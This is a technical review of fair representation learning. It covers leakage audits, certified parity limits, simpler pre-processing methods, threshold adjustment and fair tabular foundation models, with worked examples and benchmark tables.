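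On two chest X-ray tasks, the parity encoders lost only 0.01 of AUC and halved or nearly halved the equalized odds gap. But a separate model could still predict the patient's sex from their representations with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many of the good results in earlier papers also came from encoders that removed only the excess group information and left the part that predicts the label.

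### Evidence from use

No published study appears to have measured the gaps between groups in decisions made by a working system that uses a fair representation. The clinical data above are real, but the researchers ran their models on past records, and the models they transferred between clinics did not use fair representations.

The evidence on practice comes from developers. *Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025) studied teams that build recommender systems (software that chooses what to show each user). The teams preferred "multidimensional debiasing" to traditional methods based on demographic groups, and relied more on intuitive metrics than on academic ones. They also had difficulty reconciling fairness work with their own roles and with organisational constraints, including the involvement of legal and compliance staff. A fair representation needs a recorded group and usually a formal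 metric, so these habits may partly explain the lack of cases, at least for recommender systems.

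## Audits of what the representations still reveal

Before releasing a representation, a data owner can test how well it hides the group. The owner already has the sensitive attribute, so the test is to try to recover it:

1. Freeze the encoder and use it on people who were not in its training data.
2. With some of those people, train new models to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation. Use several kinds of model, at least as powerful as anything a user might build.
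3. Measure the best model's accuracy on the remaining people, averaged across the groups.

If a classifier predicts group membership from the representation with an average accuracy of 60% across two groups, then by the reasoning behind the LAFTR bound, a user of the representation could produce a demographic parity gap of 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20.

The adversary from training is no substitute for this test, because the encoder was trained to defeat that particular adversary. Suppose Z consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1. In group 0 the two numbers are always equal, and in group 1 they are always opposite. Each number by itself is +1 for half of each group, so a logistic-regression adversary settles on weights of zero, does no better than guessing, and gives the encoder no signal to remove the group information. But a decision tree that uses both numbers recovers everyone's group, and a bank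 that approves only people whose numbers are equal approves all of group 0 and nobody in group 1.

### An audit of eight methods

Researchers often run a test like this with a few classifiers and don't always report the settings. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) instead used automated machine learning, software that prepares the data, then tries and tunes many kinds of model. They audited eight methods on six datasets: Adult, Compas, a German credit dataset, a bank's marketing records, and the census income task for Alaska and Hawaii. They picked those two states because complex models predicted race much better than linear ones there, so race should be hard to hide.

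For each method and dataset, the audit used 15 random splits into training and test records. Each split involved trying 100 settings, keeping the one that predicted the source label best, and retraining the encoder at 11 fairness weights from 0 to 1. This took about 225,000 model fits and produced 7,920 encoders. The automated software then fitted about 110,000 models to predict the sensitive attribute, or roughly 14 per encoder.

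| Method | How it removes group information | Random or rounded output? | Attribute recoverable at strong fairness weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebiasClassifier | Representation adversary | No | Yes |
| Deep Domain Confusion | Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty | No | Yes |
| NVP | Moves group information into one variable and sets it to zero | No | Yes |
| Prototype method of Zemel and colleagues | Parity loss | No, in the toolkit version | Yes |
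| Variational method of Louizos and colleagues | Random draws and MMD penalty | Random | Hardly |
| ICVAE | Random draws and mutual information penalty | Random | Hardly |
| BinaryMI | Random units that output 0 or 1, and mutual information penalty | Both | Hardly |
| DetBinaryMI | The same, without the randomness | Rounded | Hardly |

The models trained on the first four kinds of representation stayed well above chance at many or all fairness weights, while those trained on the last four did about as well as chance at high weights.

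This difference was not visible in the methods' predictions. On most datasets, the eight methods had similar trade-offs between accuracy and parity, and the adversarial encoder had the best trade-off on Compas. An owner who checked only the predictions could have released a representation from which race could be recovered. Cerrato and colleagues point out that when the label is correlated with the group, a classifier that predicts the label badly will also look relatively fair, whatever its representation contains.

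The audit may somewhat underrate the adversarial encoder. The researchers chose the settings with the fairness weight at zero, where the adversary has no influence on the encoder, so the search did not select for a strong adversary. For the prototype method, they used a toolkit that always returns the same continuous representation for the same record. If the owner instead drew one prototype at random for each person and released only that, the output would be both random and coarse.

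### Must a deterministic network keep the information?

Cerrato and colleagues also give a theorem to explain the result. It covers networks whose layers multiply their input by a table of weights, add constants and apply an activation function that never maps two inputs to the same output, such as tanh. For every layer of such a network,

I(Z; A) = I(X; A)

where I is mutual information. In words, the representation contains exactly as much information about the sensitive attribute as the original record, however long the training. The argument is short:

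1. Different records always get different representations.
2. Somebody with unlimited precision could therefore work back from a representation to the record.
3. Whatever the record reveals about the group, the representation reveals too.

The problem is in the first step, which Cerrato and colleagues assert holds even when the representation has fewer dimensions than the record. For example, a layer that computes tanh(x₁ + x₂) reduces two columns to one number and maps the records (1, 0) and (0, 1) both to tanh(1). Any weight matrix with more inputs than outputs merges some inputs in this way, and the activation function cannot separate them again.

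The step holds for nearly every network on a finite dataset. With 1,000 different records and arbitrary weights, the chance that two records get exactly the same number is zero. Each person then has a unique code, so a lookup table from codes to groups would be right for all 1,000. But the table doesn't help with new loan applicants, who are the people users care about.

The theorem can fail completely when the data has continuous columns. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, each record consists of the group r and a measurement u, which averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1 and has the same spread in both. The record reveals the group with certainty because it contains r. A deterministic network with an activation function that the theorem allows produces the representation tanh(u − r), which has the same distribution in both groups and therefore reveals nothing about the group.

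The theorem is closer to the truth when all the columns are categorical. Suppose a record has two yes-or-no columns, a and b, where b is the group. An encoder trained to ignore b might still give it a tiny weight and output a + 0.001b. The four possible values are 0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001, so the output still reveals the group. A decision tree with enough splits would recover it, but a small neural network might fail to. Rounding the output to two decimal places would remove the group information permanently.

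Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that information can exist and still be hard to extract, and that computers have limited precision. They also say the theorem doesn't cover random encoders, rounded ones or those that use ReLU, an activation function that turns every negative input into zero. But in a separate test, their ReLU version of the adversarial encoder also leaked. So did NVP, which is not one-to-one because it deliberately discards one variable. The theorem can't explain either case, so weak training pressure probably accounts for much of the leakage.

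The audit's practical lesson does not depend on the theorem. DetBinaryMI is deterministic, yet rounding made it hide the group about as well as the random methods did. Cerrato and colleagues also recommend testing encoders on data with a known distribution, so that an owner could calculate how much the best adversary should recover.

### Debiased models that reveal more than ordinary ones

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues had already run a similar test on about 3,000 models in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021). Some models used the Adult dataset, with age as the sensitive attribute. Others classified pictures of handwritten digits as even or odd, with a red or blue background as the sensitive attribute. Because these pictures were artificial, the researchers could set how rare blue backgrounds were and how strongly they correlated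 with even digits. They compared four versions of LAFTR and three other encoders with ordinary networks, all on balanced test data.

Reddy and colleagues froze each model and trained a classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from its internal features. The classifier often did better on the debiased models than on the ordinary ones, even when the debiased models made fairer predictions. They suspect that the fairness came mostly from loss functions that give each group equal weight, and much less from removing information about the attribute. The models also kept more information about attributes that were more prominent. For example, they kept more about the background, which fills most of the picture, than about the position of a small grey box.

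Each reported figure is the best over many settings, so a model's fairness and leakage figures may come from different versions of it. The method of Zhang and colleagues was also tried but dropped, because it remained very unstable even after an extensive search for good settings.

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) audited adversarial debiasing in *FAIRSPLIT*. Their method, FairSplit, divides a network's features into a Fair Space, which the classifier uses, and a Sensitive Space, which it does not receive. An HSIC dependence penalty pushes group information out of the Fair Space, and a reward for dependence draws it into the Sensitive Space. They trained a linear model and a small neural network to predict the sensitive attribute from the features that each method's classifier receives. The table gives their average accuracy across groups, in percent.

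| Method | Adult, linear | Adult, network | UTKFace, linear | UTKFace, network | Compas, linear | Compas, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 33 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| No fairness term | 71.7 | 79.1 | 69.4 | 68.2 | 45.1 | 48.5 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 80.0 | 80.1 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 48.7 | 47.8 |
| FairSplit | 60.5 | 78.5 | 48.9 | 60.6 | 25.3 | 35.2 |

(UTKFace is a set of face photographs with three racial groups. Compas here has four groups, which combine sex and age.)

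Adversarial debiasing left the group as easy to recover as it was with no fairness term, and on Adult a linear model recovered it more easily. One would expect this, since the adversary sees only the output. FairSplit made the group much harder for linear models to recover, but its advantage on Adult almost disappeared against the neural network. Predicting the group with 78.5% accuracy would let a user produce a parity gap of 0.57, though FairSplit's own income classifier had a gap of only 0.01.

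### A new task on cleaned features

Shkabrii and colleagues also tested FairSplit on a new task. They started from three large pretrained image models and learned a Fair Space for predicting whether a celebrity has high cheekbones, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They then froze that space and trained a new linear classifier on it, without using gender, to predict whether the person is young. Compared with the same transfer without a fairness term, the parity gap fell from 21–24 percentage points to 9–12. Average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell by three to four points.

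Fairness does transfer in these results, but this depends on how the user builds the classifier. On CLIP, one of the three pretrained models, a linear model could barely predict gender from the Fair Spaces, at 50% to 64% accuracy. A small neural network predicted it with 97.2% accuracy from the Fair Space learned for cheekbones. A user with that network could produce a parity gap of 0.94 from the same features that gave the linear classifier a gap of 0.09. FairSplit's theorem covers only linear classifiers and limits the gap in their average scores, not in their decisions. That limit was 2 to 14 times the measured gap.

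KINDER, the method of Mogharabin and colleagues, tries to remove nonlinear traces of group membership as well. Like the method of Louizos and colleagues, it computes many random functions of the representation, but it then deletes the directions in which the groups' averages differ and passes on the rest. The owner needs to know each person's group only to estimate those directions, and can then clean new records without that information.

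The guarantee covers whichever statistics the owner chose to equalise. If only the averages are equalised, the groups can still differ in how widely their values spread. Versions of KINDER that also equalise the spread, and statistics beyond it, remove more of the difference between groups but change the features more. Equalising the chosen statistics guarantees full independence from the group only if they capture every relevant difference.

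On Moji, a dataset of tweets, KINDER lowered the HSIC between the features and the group. However, a low dependence score is weaker evidence that the group is hidden than a failed attempt to recover it, as the MMD figures in the LAFTR transfer experiment showed. Most of the KINDER results measure performance gaps on known tasks. For example, the largest gap in true positive rates on Moji fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points, while accuracy fell by 0.9. Such results are little evidence of whether someone else could safely use the features for a new task.

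### Leakage and equal performance

Leakage would be a useful shortcut for judging a single classifier too if removing group information made predictions more equal. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) tests whether it does, using two language tasks. (Aili Shen is not the Shen who wrote *Fair Representation*.) The Moji task is to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the sensitive attribute is whether the tweet is in African American or Standard American English. In the training data, 80% of the African American English tweets are happy and 80% of the Standard American English tweets are sad, but the test data are balanced. The Bios task is to predict which of 28 professions a short biography describes, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

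The gap below combines the differences between the two groups' true positive rates over all classes. Leakage is the accuracy of a neural network that predicts the group from the classifier's last hidden layer. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Moji gap | Moji leakage | Bios gap | Bios leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 38.8 | 87.9 | 14.9 | 98.0 |
| Repeated linear projection | 14.4 | 86.7 | 11.4 | 97.6 |
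| Three representation adversaries | 9.6 | 78.8 | 9.4 | 88.6 |
| Resampling the training data | 9.4 | 88.4 | 10.5 | 98.0 |
| Balancing the loss across groups | 9.9 | 85.7 | 11.6 | 97.2 |
| Giving the model the group, with balanced training | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9.6 | 100.0 |
| Mixing the groups' features | 11.9 | 54.2 | 15.7 | 76.3 |
| Mixing the groups' features within each class | 15.9 | 80.1 | 14.8 | 84.9 |

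The model that receives the group as an input leaks it completely, yet is among the fairest on both tasks. The method that Shen and colleagues propose, which mixes the groups' features, leaks least, but on Bios its performance gap between groups is larger than with no debiasing. Across the methods, the correlation between low leakage and equal performance was 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on Bios.

Those correlations rest on only eight methods. The researchers drew 20,000 random points for each group of similar methods, but the points came from curves fitted to five runs per method, so they add no evidence. The individual rows are stronger evidence than the correlations.

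These results don't contradict the LAFTR bound, which limits the parity gap when leakage is low. High leakage doesn't guarantee a large gap, because a classifier may not use the group information in the representation. The bound also doesn't limit differences in true positive rates. On Bios, where gender correlates with profession, hiding gender probably also hides part of what distinguishes the professions. Leakage is therefore a poor measure of fairness for a bank with one task, but it still matters to a data owner, because the next user may train a classifier that does use the group information.

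Shen and colleagues treat their leakage figures as lower limits, since a better attacker might recover more. Their results hint that the attacker did miss some information. The method that mixes the groups' features has a gap of 11.9 points on Moji. If the classifier labels African American English tweets happy too often, as the training data would encourage, and the gap is similar for happy and sad tweets, then guessing the group from the classifier's prediction alone would be right about 56% of the time. The attacker, which had access to the whole hidden layer, was right 54.2% of the time.

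### Limits that cover every classifier

An audit can only prove that a representation is unsafe. Even if the best of a hundred models recovers little about the sensitive attribute, a better one may recover a lot. A certificate gives an upper limit on the score of the best possible adversary, and therefore on the parity gap of any downstream classifier.

The easiest case is a representation with few possible values, such as the leaves of FARE's decision tree. Suppose there are three leaves.

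| | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Group 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |

A user can only choose which leaves to approve. Approving leaf 1 alone gives a gap of 0.20, the largest possible. Finding the best adversary requires no training, because anyone can read it from the table.

However, the owner has to estimate these percentages from a sample, and the errors add up across leaves. If the two groups were identical and spread evenly over 200 leaves, a sample of 10,000 people from each group would show an apparent maximum gap of about 0.08 by chance alone. With 10 leaves, it would be about 0.02. The owner therefore has to choose between a detailed representation and a tight certificate, which is why FARE lost its certificate in the TransFair tests when it used thousands of leaves.

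Fair Normalizing Flows can produce a continuous representation for which the owner can calculate how probable each value is in each group. The best adversary guesses the group in which a value is more probable, so the owner can also calculate how well that adversary would do. Each group's network is one-to-one, but people from different groups can still end up at the same value, which can hide their group. For instance, if the scores in group 1 are all one point higher, subtracting a point from them makes the groups identical. The method needs to know each person's group when it encodes new records, as Cerrato and colleagues note.

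The calculation also requires the distribution of the original records in each group, which an owner can usually only estimate. Suppose the estimated share of any set of records can be off by up to 0.05 in each group. A calculated limit of 0.10 must then be raised to 0.20.

### Choosing the threshold and the confidence

FRG, the 2025 method of Luo and colleagues, lets the owner choose the largest acceptable parity gap, ε, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ. It works as follows:

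1. Set aside 10% of the training records for a final test.
2. On the other 90%, train an encoder that reconstructs the records as well as possible while its estimated limit on the gap stays below ε. FRG can deliberately inflate that estimate, because the same records serve again and again during training and make the encoder look fairer than it is.
3. Freeze the encoder and train a new adversary on the same 90%.
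4. Run the adversary on the records set aside and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the groups.
5. Release the encoder if the whole interval lies within ε of zero. Otherwise report that there is no solution.

FRG does not go back and try another encoder after a failure, because with enough attempts an unfair one would eventually pass by luck.

Suppose the final test has 1,000 people from each group, and the adversary outputs 1 for 53% of one group and 50% of the other. The difference is 0.03, and with δ = 0.1 the upper end of the interval is about 0.067. The encoder passes if ε is 0.08 and fails if it is 0.04. With 10,000 people from each group, the upper end would be 0.042, still slightly above the stricter threshold. Small thresholds are hard to certify on Adult because fewer than 3,000 records are set aside in total.

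Luo and colleagues tested FRG on Adult, Heritage Health and the census income task for California, with δ = 0.1 and 20 training runs for each threshold. FRG stayed within the threshold in at least 90% of the runs and also returned an encoder in at least 90%. Twenty runs are only a rough check, because a method that truly fails one time in five would still fail two or fewer times in 20 runs about 20% of the time.

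FARE also reliably stayed within the thresholds, but its certificates were often several times larger. The owner cannot set a certificate directly, so Luo and colleagues had to search for settings that gave roughly the right certificate, and several thresholds ended up with the same certificate. FRG also usually gave more accurate predictions than FARE, especially at small thresholds.

The δ guarantee is that, across possible datasets, FRG releases an unfair encoder at most 10% of the time. Runs that release nothing count as successes. If FRG found no solution for 95% of datasets and released an unfair encoder for the other 5%, the guarantee would hold even though every released encoder was unfair. An owner therefore also needs to know how often the method returns a solution on data like theirs.

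### What the certificates assume about future data

| Method | What the owner calculates | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Normalizing Flows | The probability of each representation in each group | The estimated distributions of the original records are accurate |
| FARE | The share of each group in each leaf | The sample is a random draw from the population that users will serve |
| FRG | The score of a trained adversary on the records set aside | The same, and the sample is large and the adversary close to the best possible |

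Luo and colleagues considered replacing FRG's adversary with limits that need no training, but found them too loose to be useful. The adversary is therefore the weakest part of FRG's guarantee. An owner could strengthen it with an automated search like the one Cerrato and colleagues used, as long as the search doesn't use the records set aside for the final test.

None of the three certificates covers a change in the kind of people within each group. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this for FRG, but say that FRG can handle changes in the labels because parity doesn't involve them. That is true when a user predicts something new about the same people, but not when the share of positive cases changes and the records change with it, as in the experiments by Parikh and colleagues.

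An owner who has a sample of the bank's applicants can measure the change with another audit. For each group separately, the owner trains a model to tell the bank's applicants from the people in the original data by their representations alone. If the model's average accuracy is 54%, some classifier's approval rate for that group differs by at least 0.08 between the two populations. If the result is the same for the other group, both differences are added to the certificate, so a certified limit of 0.08 rises to at least 0.24. A better model might find a larger difference, which would raise the limit further.

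## Comparisons with simpler pre-processing

Training an encoder against an adversary is slow and unstable, and audits show that the learned representation can still reveal group membership. Some simpler methods need only a few lines of arithmetic to reweight the training records or adjust the data columns directly.

### Reweighing, worked by hand

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, illustrate reweighing with ten job applicants. The employer hired four of the five men and two of the five women, a gap of 0.40. Reweighing gives each record a weight that makes sex and hiring look unrelated:

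weight = (share of applicants in the group × share with the label) ÷ share with both

Half the applicants are women, and 60% of all applicants got a job. If sex and hiring were unrelated, 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants would be women who got a job. The actual share is 20%, so each woman who got a job gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5.

| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
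| Men, hired | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Women, hired | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |

In the weighted data, the hiring rate is 3 out of 5 for both sexes, and a model then learns from the weighted records.

The other columns are unchanged, so a model can still reproduce the gap from them. Of the five men, three applied for board posts and two for healthcare jobs. Of the five women, three applied for education jobs, one for healthcare and one for the board. The weighted hiring rate is 100% for board posts, 53% for healthcare and 0% for education. A model that used only the job type to predict the more likely outcome would accept all the men and two of the women, a gap of 0.60, which is larger than the employer's.

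The weights also suit only one label. Two of the men and two of the women have university degrees, so sex and having a degree are unrelated in the original data. With the hiring weights, the share with degrees becomes 55% for men and 27% for women. A model trained on the weighted records to predict education would learn from a gap of 0.28 that reweighing created.

Kamiran and Calders also tested "massaging", which changes the labels of a few borderline people, and sampling, which duplicates some records and drops others. In the example, massaging would relabel one rejected woman as hired and one hired man as rejected. On Adult, a decision tree trained on unmodified data had a demographic parity gap of 16.5 percentage points and an accuracy of 86.1%. Sampling that targeted borderline people reduced the gap to 3.3 points and accuracy to 84.3%. Removing the sex column left the gap on Adult almost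 unchanged at 16.7 points, but roughly halved it on Dutch census data, from 34.9 to 17.9.

These are good results for such simple methods, but the methods all need the task label. A data owner who doesn't know what users will predict can't calculate the weights, and a user who receives the weights can ignore them.

### Adjusting the columns

Three other methods change the columns and need no label at all, so an owner could apply them before anyone has chosen a task.

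The disparate impact remover, by Feldman and colleagues, gives each column the same distribution in every group. Suppose three people in group 0 have test scores of 40, 50 and 60, and three in group 1 have 60, 70 and 80. The remover could give the lowest scorer in each group 50, the middle one 60 and the highest 70. The order within each group stays the same, but the score no longer reveals the group. The data owner can choose how far the values move, to trade fairness against accuracy.

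The remover treats each column separately, so it can't hide group membership that only a combination of columns reveals. In the earlier example of two numbers that are always equal in one group and always opposite in the other, each number already has the same distribution in both groups, so the remover would change nothing and a decision tree could still recover everyone's group.

Fairlearn's correlation remover is a linear projection. It predicts each column from the sensitive attribute with a linear regression and subtracts the part of the prediction that depends on the attribute. If a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and men work 42.5 hours a week on average and women 37.2, it subtracts 2.65 hours from each man's total and adds 2.65 to each woman's, so both groups average 39.85. A linear model can then no longer recover the group, though a nonlinear one may.

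Principal component analysis replaces many columns with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between people as possible. Fair principal component analysis allows only sums on which the groups have equal averages. If the groups' averages differ by 3 in one column and 4 in another, the sum 4x − 3y is allowed, because 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0. The owner can find these sums by removing the direction (3, 4) from every record and running the ordinary analysis on what remains. Oneto and colleagues impose the same condition but choose sums that predict the source labels. Choosing them by variation avoids the need for labels, but it may discard a column that varies little and predicts the target well. (Some researchers use the same name for a method that makes reconstruction errors equal across groups, which does not hide the group.)

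| Method | What it changes | Needs the target label? | Needs each new person's group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights of the training records | Yes | No |
| Massaging | Some training labels | Yes | No |
| Disparate impact remover | Each column separately | No | Yes |
| Correlation remover | Each column separately | No | Yes |
| Fair principal component analysis | Replaces the columns with weighted sums | No | No |

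### The comparisons in the 2013 paper

Zemel and colleagues compared their prototype method with three others: ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression with a penalty on the dependence between prediction and group, and a naive Bayes classifier trained on massaged labels. They used three datasets:

- **German credit:** 1,000 bank customers, labelled as good or bad credit risks, with age as the sensitive attribute.
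- **Adult:** 45,222 people, with income as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute.
- **Heritage Health:** 147,473 patients with 1,157 columns each. The label was whether the patient would spend any days in hospital that year, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient was over 65.

"Learning Fair Representations" tuned each method on validation data in two ways, choosing the settings that gave either the smallest gap between the groups' average predictions or the largest difference between accuracy and that gap. Under both rules, the prototype method had very small gaps and fairly high accuracy on all three datasets. Massaging did well on Adult but much worse on the larger health dataset. The penalised logistic regression limited the gap more consistently than massaging but didn't match the prototype method overall.

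The prototype method also scored best on consistency, which measures how closely each person's prediction matches those of the most similar people in the data. However, a model that gave everyone the same prediction would get a perfect consistency score.

To measure how well the representation hid the group, Zemel and colleagues compared the groups' average probabilities for each prototype. On Adult, the largest difference was 0.0027. If there were ten prototypes, for example, no weighted average of the probabilities could differ between the groups by more than about 0.014. This limit does not apply to nonlinear classifiers, such as the random forest that Louizos and colleagues later used to recover the attribute.

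Zemel and colleagues tested transfer on the Adult dataset with age removed from the records. They trained the encoder with income as the source label and sex as the sensitive attribute, then trained a linear model on the prototype probabilities to predict age. Its accuracy was less than 7% lower than that of a linear model trained on the raw records, and the gap between the sexes was more than 97% smaller.

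This was early evidence that fairness could transfer, but the test was favourable. It used a linear model, for which equal average probabilities give a guarantee, and it had the same people in both tasks and only one target task. It didn't include massaging or any other simple method, so it doesn't show whether the encoder was necessary. Massaged income labels would not have helped predict age, but the disparate impact remover or the correlation remover could have cleaned the same columns without an encoder.

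### Independent benchmarks

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) compared the disparate impact remover with three methods that change how a model learns. They used the Adult and German credit datasets, two versions of ProPublica's criminal records, and the exam results of 118 firefighters in a promotion dispute that reached the US Supreme Court. They ran each method on ten random splits of the data, with two-thirds for training and one-third for testing.

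No method was best overall for either accuracy or fairness. Friedler and colleagues found that the fairness of the same method varied surprisingly from one split of the data to another, which they had not seen earlier papers mention. Rankings based on a single split, probably including many of the early results in this field, may therefore be due to luck. The researchers also found that many fairness measures were strongly correlated, so a method that did well on one often did well on others.

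The disparate impact remover's accuracy sometimes depended on how the data recorded race. With support vector machines as the downstream classifier, accuracy was consistently higher when the data had only two racial groups than when it kept the full list. With most other classifiers, the choice made little difference. Friedler and colleagues suspect that the remover preserves more information when each group is large, because it adjusts the records group by group. The method will therefore probably work less well on data with several small groups.

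That benchmark did not include the prototype method, but Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) did in *ABCFair*. They tested ten methods, four of them pre-processing: the prototype method, a data repairer that tries to remove the relationship between the columns and the group, label flipping, and a method that over- or undersamples groups. They ran each method with a range of fairness strengths and five random seeds, then measured how well it could predict while keeping unfairness below a set limit. They defined unfairness as the largest relative difference between a group's rate and the overall rate. If 30% of everyone gets a positive prediction, a limit of 0.10 requires every group's rate to be between 27% and 33%.

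The main results are for the census task of predicting public health insurance. Pre-processing methods struggled to meet the strictest limits, no matter how strong the fairness setting was. When the groups were combinations of sex, age and race, the prototype method met limits that the other three often missed, but its AUC was 0.63, against 0.81 for a model with no fairness measure. When Defrance and colleagues judged yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, the prototype method met none of their limits.

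LAFTR did better in this benchmark, which used it to train a single predictor. It reached good trade-offs even on equal opportunity, which the version tested did not directly target. Defrance and colleagues take this as a sign that it reduces bias at a "deeper" level than methods that only adjust the data. But they trained and tested every method on the same task, so the benchmark doesn't show whether LAFTR keeps this advantage on a new task.

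They also tested the methods on data about 856 school students, which included both human guesses about how the students would do, presumably biased, and the actual outcomes. Fairer models trained on the guesses were less accurate at predicting the guesses, as usual, but more accurate at predicting the outcomes. The methods with the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the outcomes. The dataset is small, but the result suggests that benchmarks with biased labels can rank methods in the wrong order.

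Defrance and colleagues argue that a dataset's provider cannot guarantee the fairness of models that others train on it, since those people may introduce new biases. This claim is true of reweighing and label flipping, which leave the columns intact. It is too strong for a representation with a certified limit on the parity gap, because the limit covers every classifier that uses only that representation. The claim holds again if the user adds other data or serves a different population.

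The prototype method performs poorly in *ABCFair* but generally ranks well in the comparison by Simson and colleagues. This may be because a ranking that combines accuracy and fairness can favour a method that gives up a lot of accuracy, whereas *ABCFair* reports that loss directly.

### Adjusting the thresholds of an ordinary model

A bank that trains its own model may not need any of these methods. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared them with a simpler approach: training the most accurate model possible, then choosing a separate approval threshold for each group. They trained about 11,000 models across 11 settings, which were five census tasks with four racial groups, the same five tasks with only the two largest groups, and a health care survey.

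The comparison covered 20 combinations of model and fairness method, each trained with 50 random settings on each dataset. The two pre-processing methods, the prototype method and the correlation remover, were each paired with boosted trees, a random forest, a neural network and logistic regression. The other methods added fairness constraints during training.

Fairness methods often start from different underlying models, so a method can look better just because its model is more accurate. Cruz and Hardt dealt with this by "unprocessing" each finished model, which means finding the group thresholds that make its scores most accurate, ignoring fairness. Suppose a fair lending model approves people in group 0 above a score of 0.6 and people in group 1 above 0.4, and is 80% accurate. If its highest possible accuracy is 82%, reached with a threshold of 0.5 for both groups, 82% is the figure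 to compare with an unconstrained model. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds to satisfy equalized odds at various levels of strictness.

On every dataset, adjusting the thresholds of that model matched or beat all the other models at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The two pre-processing methods did poorly. The prototype method could make very fair predictions, but only with a steep loss of accuracy. On two of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing was a boosted-tree model that used data from the correlation remover, so the remover had done little to prevent trees from making accurate predictions.

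This result makes sense in theory because if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, adjusting its thresholds gives nearly the best possible fair classifier. Boosted trees probably produce such scores on census tables. Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text, where the scores may be further from ideal. Other researchers have constructed theoretical cases in which adjusting thresholds works badly.

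The result also concerns yes-or-no decisions, not scores. In the *ABCFair* benchmark, threshold adjustment was among the best methods for such decisions. With the three attributes considered separately, only threshold adjustment and one other method could meet the two stricter parity limits. At the strictest limit, threshold adjustment was 77.5% accurate, compared with 78.8% for a model with no fairness measure. But it cut AUC from 0.81 to about 0.70 or less, because yes-or-no decisions don't rank people who get the same answer.

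An owner who only releases data cannot use this approach. The thresholds apply to a score for the target task, and the owner doesn't have the labels needed to train a model that produces that score. The user also makes the final decisions and can choose any threshold. The method requires the group column, and if the owner released it, a willing user could set fair thresholds, but a hostile user could discriminate openly.

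A user who is willing to treat applicants differently by group might not be able to. In 2011, Kamiran and Calders identified group-specific cut-offs as the theoretical ideal but ruled them out because an organisation may be legally accountable for a decision that uses the sensitive attribute. Among the simple methods, reweighing, massaging and fair principal component analysis avoid this problem because they do not need the applicant's group when the user makes a decision.

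### One model for many tasks

FairTFM, the table model from *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026), avoids retraining for each new task by learning from artificial datasets. Each step of its pretraining works as follows:

1. Draw an artificial dataset and remove a random column to serve as the sensitive attribute. If the column is continuous, cut it into groups of random size.
2. Split the records into context records, whose labels and groups are visible, and query records, whose labels and groups are hidden.
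3. Compute internal features for the query records. One small network, or head, uses them to predict the label, and another uses them to predict the group.
4. Train both heads to be right. When the correction from the group head reaches the rest of the network, reverse its sign, so that the shared features change to make the group harder to predict.

A weight λ sets the strength of the reversed correction. The developers chose this design because a conventional adversary would have to be trained from scratch for each of their 300,000 artificial datasets, which had 150 records and six columns each.

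According to the developers, training against every column in turn does not destroy all the useful information, because the network removes information only about the attribute marked in the context records. Any given column is sensitive in some datasets and ordinary in others, so the network does not learn to ignore it everywhere. Users mark the attribute only in the context records, so a bank does not have to provide the gender of new customers.

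The table gives averages across the 120 census tasks. "Odds gap" here means the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, not their sum.

| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 (large table model) | 0.770 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.098 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.744 | 0.116 | 0.144 | 0.097 |
| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.107 | 0.134 | 0.094 |
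| FairPFN | 0.690 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.077 | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 0.711 | 0.063 | 0.076 | 0.051 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.688 | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.025 |

The paper's headline figures mix two baselines. FairTFM reduces the gaps by 32% to 75% relative to TabPFNv2.5, but loses 5% to 11% of accuracy. The smallest accuracy loss the paper reports, 2%, is for FairTFM at λ = 0.7 relative to XGBoost. That version is as accurate as logistic regression and has gaps 27% to 31% smaller.

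FairPFN, an earlier table model trained for a causal definition of fairness, has the smallest parity gap in the table. But it is less accurate than FairTFM at λ = 10 and has no setting for adjusting the balance between accuracy and parity.

The clearest evidence that the adversary matters comes from a control model with the same network and training data but no fairness components. On ten real tasks, FairTFM at λ = 0.7 was about as accurate as the control and had consistently smaller fairness gaps.

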